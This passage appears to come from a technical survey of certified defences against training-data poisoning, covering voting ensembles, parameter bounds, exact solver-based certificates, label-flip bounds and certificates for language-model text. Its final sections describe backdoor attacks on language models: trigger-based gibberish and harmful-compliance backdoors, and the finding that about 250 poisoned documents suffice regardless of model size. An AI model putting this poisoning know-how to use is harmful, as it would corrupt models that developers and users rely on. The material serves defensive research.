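| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

A vote among k models can certify at most k/2 changes, so a large certificate requires splitting the training data into many parts, which leaves each model with less data. This hardly matters on MNIST, because a model trained on 20 digits is right about half the time and voting among 3,000 such models corrects their individual mistakes. On CIFAR-10, models trained on 50 photographs are so inaccurate that even their vote is usually wrong.

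The certified counts equal 0.85% of the training images for MNIST and 0.018% for CIFAR-10. An ordinary network reaches about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so a defender gives up about 25 percentage points of accuracy for protection against nine images. Computing time is less of an obstacle, because training all 3,000 MNIST models takes about 13.5 hours on one graphics processor, and a defender can train them in parallel. However, every prediction requires running all the models.

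The same certificate covers backdoor attacks when the defender computes it for the input with the trigger already in place. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this protects the model only if the trigger would not fool a model trained on clean data.

### Refinements and a possible ceiling

In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) split the data into smaller parts and train each model on several of them, with each part going to several models. One inserted point can then affect several models, but only a group that the method has fixed in advance. Some models in that group may already vote for the wrong class, so the attacker wastes some of the effect.

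The same researchers argue that no method can improve much on voting. They conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) that if accurate prediction requires n clean examples, a training set of N examples can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. Voting comes close to this limit because a defender can split the training set into N/n parts of n examples each and tolerate poison in nearly half the parts. With 50,000 images and a learner that needs 1,000, the limit is on the order of 50 poisoned images. They verified the conjecture in several cases, but not in general. If it is true, a defender can gain much more only by finding learners that need fewer examples.

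Splitting works badly when the data is sparse. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, studied networks of linked items in which only some items have labels. Splitting one citation network with seven classes into 281 parts would leave an average of only four labelled items in each part. With 80 parts, the vote was close to 40% accurate, compared with 79% for one model trained on everything. The researchers improved the certificates by having each model guess extra labels and links from its own part before training. An attacker's change still affects only one part, so the guarantee holds.

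### Bounding one trained model

Voting replaces the original model with hundreds of weaker ones. In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) instead bound the effect of poisoning on a single model without changing its training procedure. After each training step, they calculate a region that contains every set of parameters the attacker could have produced. If every set in the final region gives the same answer for an input, no permitted attack can change that answer.

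The calculated region tends to grow much faster than the real uncertainty. Suppose the attacker can put a parameter θ anywhere between 1 and 2, and the next training step subtracts 0.5θ. The new value lies between 0.5 and 1. A method that tracks only ranges treats θ and 0.5θ as unrelated, so it subtracts a number between 0.5 and 1 from a number between 1 and 2. The result is a range from 0 to 1.5, which is 50% wider than the original range even though the true range has halved.

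*MIBP-Cert* (2024) reduces this error by calculating the exact range of each parameter after a single training step. It then discards the relationships between parameters before the next step, so some of the error still accumulates.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* removes the error by putting all of training into one optimisation problem. Yes-or-no variables record which points the attacker changes, which points have non-zero hinge loss at each step, and how the final model classifies each test point. Other variables hold the model's weights after each step. A solver then looks for the permitted attack that causes the most test errors.

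While it runs, the solver keeps the most damaging attack found so far and a proved upper limit on the damage from any attack. When that attack's damage equals the limit, the answer is exact. The method is complete as well as sound, since with enough time it certifies every safe model. If the solver stops early, the upper limit is still valid but may be too high.

Each poisoned point replaces a clean one in the training order, so the certificate covers edits and replacements but not insertions that make the training set longer.

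Exact computation has so far worked only on very small problems. The tests used a single linear layer and at most 320 training examples, and the solver had one hour on eight processor threads. On 100 artificial points in two classes, it found the provably worst attack for up to five changed labels. With six, the number of ways to choose the labels rises from about 75 million to 1.2 billion, and the solver ran out of time. The earlier methods certified an accuracy of 0% in all of these settings, so even the unfinished calculations gave bounds at least as good.

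### Certificates for label changes

Much larger counts are possible if the attacker can change labels but not features. In Levine and Feizi's version, every model learns features from all the training images without their labels, then uses the labels from its own part. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, the vote was 89% accurate, and half of the test images were safe against 392 changed labels. These certificates do not apply to inserted images, because those would enter the shared feature learning and could affect every model.

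In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) studied the smallest number of labels an attacker must change to get a chosen answer for one test point. They count an attack as successful if some linear classifier fits all the labels after the change and gives that answer. They proved that finding this number is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

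Their proof turns a known hard problem into a poisoning problem. The known problem is to choose the fewest points in a network so that every link has at least one chosen end. In the poisoning version, changing a label corresponds to choosing a point:

- Each network point becomes a negative training example with a single 1 in its own position.
- Each link becomes a positive example with a 1 for each of its ends and another 1 in an extra position.
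- The target has a 1 only in the extra position, and the attacker wants it to be negative.

As printed, the proof works only if the classifier has no constant b. For three points that are all linked to one another, the attacker should have to change two labels. But a classifier that adds up the features and subtracts 2 gives every example its original label and makes the target negative, so the attacker needs no changes. The proof is easy to repair by adding identical positive examples with all features zero, in greater number than the points in the network. Making b negative would then require more label changes than the attack it replaces, and for any other b the original argument holds.

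Gupta and colleagues also calculated lower and upper limits on the number for 15 data sets. In one case, changing two of about 1,400 labels allowed a linear classifier to classify a handwritten 0 as a 4. The average upper limit ranged from about 1% to 31% of the training points, but the lower limits were often close to zero. On census data with 80,136 training examples, the upper limit averaged 2,542 and the lower limit averaged 87.

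Neither limit determines exactly what a trained model will do. Ordinary training often produces a model that misclassifies some of its training examples, so the model may give the attacker's answer after fewer changes than the lower limit. Changing the labels that gave the upper limit may also fail to produce that answer. When Gupta and colleagues changed those labels for the handwritten digits and retrained, they got the intended answer only 17% of the time.

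### Exact label certificates for wide networks

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, found a case where the exact count is easy to calculate. They used the fact that a neural network with infinitely wide layers, trained with a suitable loss, makes the same predictions as an SVM with a particular kernel K. They then set the SVM's constant C so low that every training point has the full weight C, whatever its label. With two classes, the score of a test input x is

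score(x) = C · Σ yᵢK(xᵢ, x).

Each label now makes a fixed contribution to the score, and changing the label reverses the sign of that contribution. Suppose five labels contribute 4, 3, 2, 1 and −1, for a total of 9. Changing the label that contributes 4 lowers the total to 1. Changing the one that contributes 3 as well lowers it to −5, which reverses the answer. The best attack always changes the labels with the largest contributions first, so the exact minimum here is two changes.

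This is consistent with the NP-completeness result. Gupta and colleagues' attacker can choose among all the classifiers that fit the changed labels, whereas this SVM weighs every label in a fixed way and is not specially fitted to any of them.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues also used these counts to improve the certificates for voting. Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2 and the leading class would win a tie. The ordinary certificate covers three label changes, because changing the result takes four lost votes and a single changed label might be enough to lose each one. If a calculation shows that switching any of the eight models takes at least 20 changed labels, the attacker must change at least 80, so the result is safe against 79.

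With this extra information, using fewer parts can give a stronger guarantee. In one CIFAR-10 test, the median certificate was 219 label changes with 10 parts and 173 with 1,000. In another, a single model trained on all the data still had some certified accuracy at 1,000 changes, or 2% of the labels. With 1,000 parts, Levine and Feizi's certificates cannot exceed 500 changes. Their median of 392 is higher than 219, but it comes from a different base model, so the comparison between 10 and 1,000 parts shows only how the number of parts affected one kind of model.

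The certificates for a single network are exact only if its layers are infinitely wide. For a real network, the error shrinks as the layers get wider, but Mohgaonkar and colleagues don't say how large it is for a network of a particular size. The CIFAR-10 network also had no non-linear activation and received features from a separate, pretrained network, so it was much simpler than an ordinary image classifier.

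To certify votes among finite-width networks, Mohgaonkar and colleagues used the parameter bounds of Sosnin and colleagues, who had suggested combining their method with voting. They also report that these bounds can become useless after a few training steps, especially with more than two classes.

### Certificates for generated text

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Voting on each token separately doesn't certify a whole sentence, because each token depends on the ones before it. If an attacker can change the third token, the certificate for the tenth no longer applies. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore calculates the number of poisoned points each token in turn is certified against, and uses the smallest number for the whole passage.

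They also distinguish two guarantees: stability, which means that the attacker cannot change the text at all, and validity, which means that the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful text. Stability is often stricter than necessary, since replacing "you should" with "it is best to" does no harm.

Suppose ten models vote on the next token. Five vote for "water", four for "soap" and one for "bleach". An attacker can change the output to "soap" by switching one vote from "water" to "soap". Making "bleach" the outright winner takes three switches, two from "water" and one from "soap", which give "bleach" four votes and leave the others with three each. Two switches are too few because "bleach" would have only three votes, while "water" or "soap" would still have at least four.

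In their largest test, Ghitu and Wicker certified a model that chooses which software tool to call. They split 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and, on each part, fine-tuned a copy of a language model with about a billion parameters. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to produce a different valid tool call. This is almost the highest count possible with 500 models.

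The ensemble chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. But running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor raised the response time from 0.3 seconds to 150 seconds. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the ensemble about six times faster, but lowered the median certificate to 163 and accuracy to 54%.

Open-ended text is harder to protect. Ghitu and Wicker split human preference data into 20 parts and used them to train models to give helpful and harmless answers. With up to nine changed examples, they could guarantee the first token for 46% of prompts with one model family and 10% with another. A run-off between the two leading tokens raised these figures to 62% and 42%. Even with the run-off, the guaranteed stretch of unchanged text averaged about one token.

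Actual attacks did much less damage than the certificates allow. When an attacker poisoned 10% of the preference data, the most successful backdoor worked 49% of the time against a single model and 6% against the ensemble. However, the certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. All the models in these ensembles start from the same pretrained model, so a poisoned document in the pretraining data could affect every vote.

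### About 250 documents, whatever the size of the model

Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker would need to poison a certain share of the pretraining data, such as 0.1%. Even that share would be hard to supply for a large model, because the training set is so big. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether success depends on the share of poisoned documents or on their number.

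They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each model received about 20 tokens of training data per parameter, so larger models received proportionally more data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise.

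With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked in models of every size, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Poisoning 0.1% of the largest model's training data would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues taught an 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

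One likely reason is that clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so adding more of them does little to counteract the attack. The same weakness let an attacker tilt the SVM in the earlier two-feature example. A limit on average error would not rule out such a backdoor either, because the trigger is so rare in clean data.

The experiments covered only a few simple backdoors, and more complicated behaviour might require more poisoned documents. In a separate test with a backdoor that switched the model's language, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the safety training that companies do before release.

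A voting ensemble could in principle guarantee an answer against 250 inserted documents, even when the input contains the trigger, but it would need at least 500 models that all agree. If a defender split the largest model's 260 billion training tokens evenly among 500 models, each would receive 520 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, 500 times smaller than the original.
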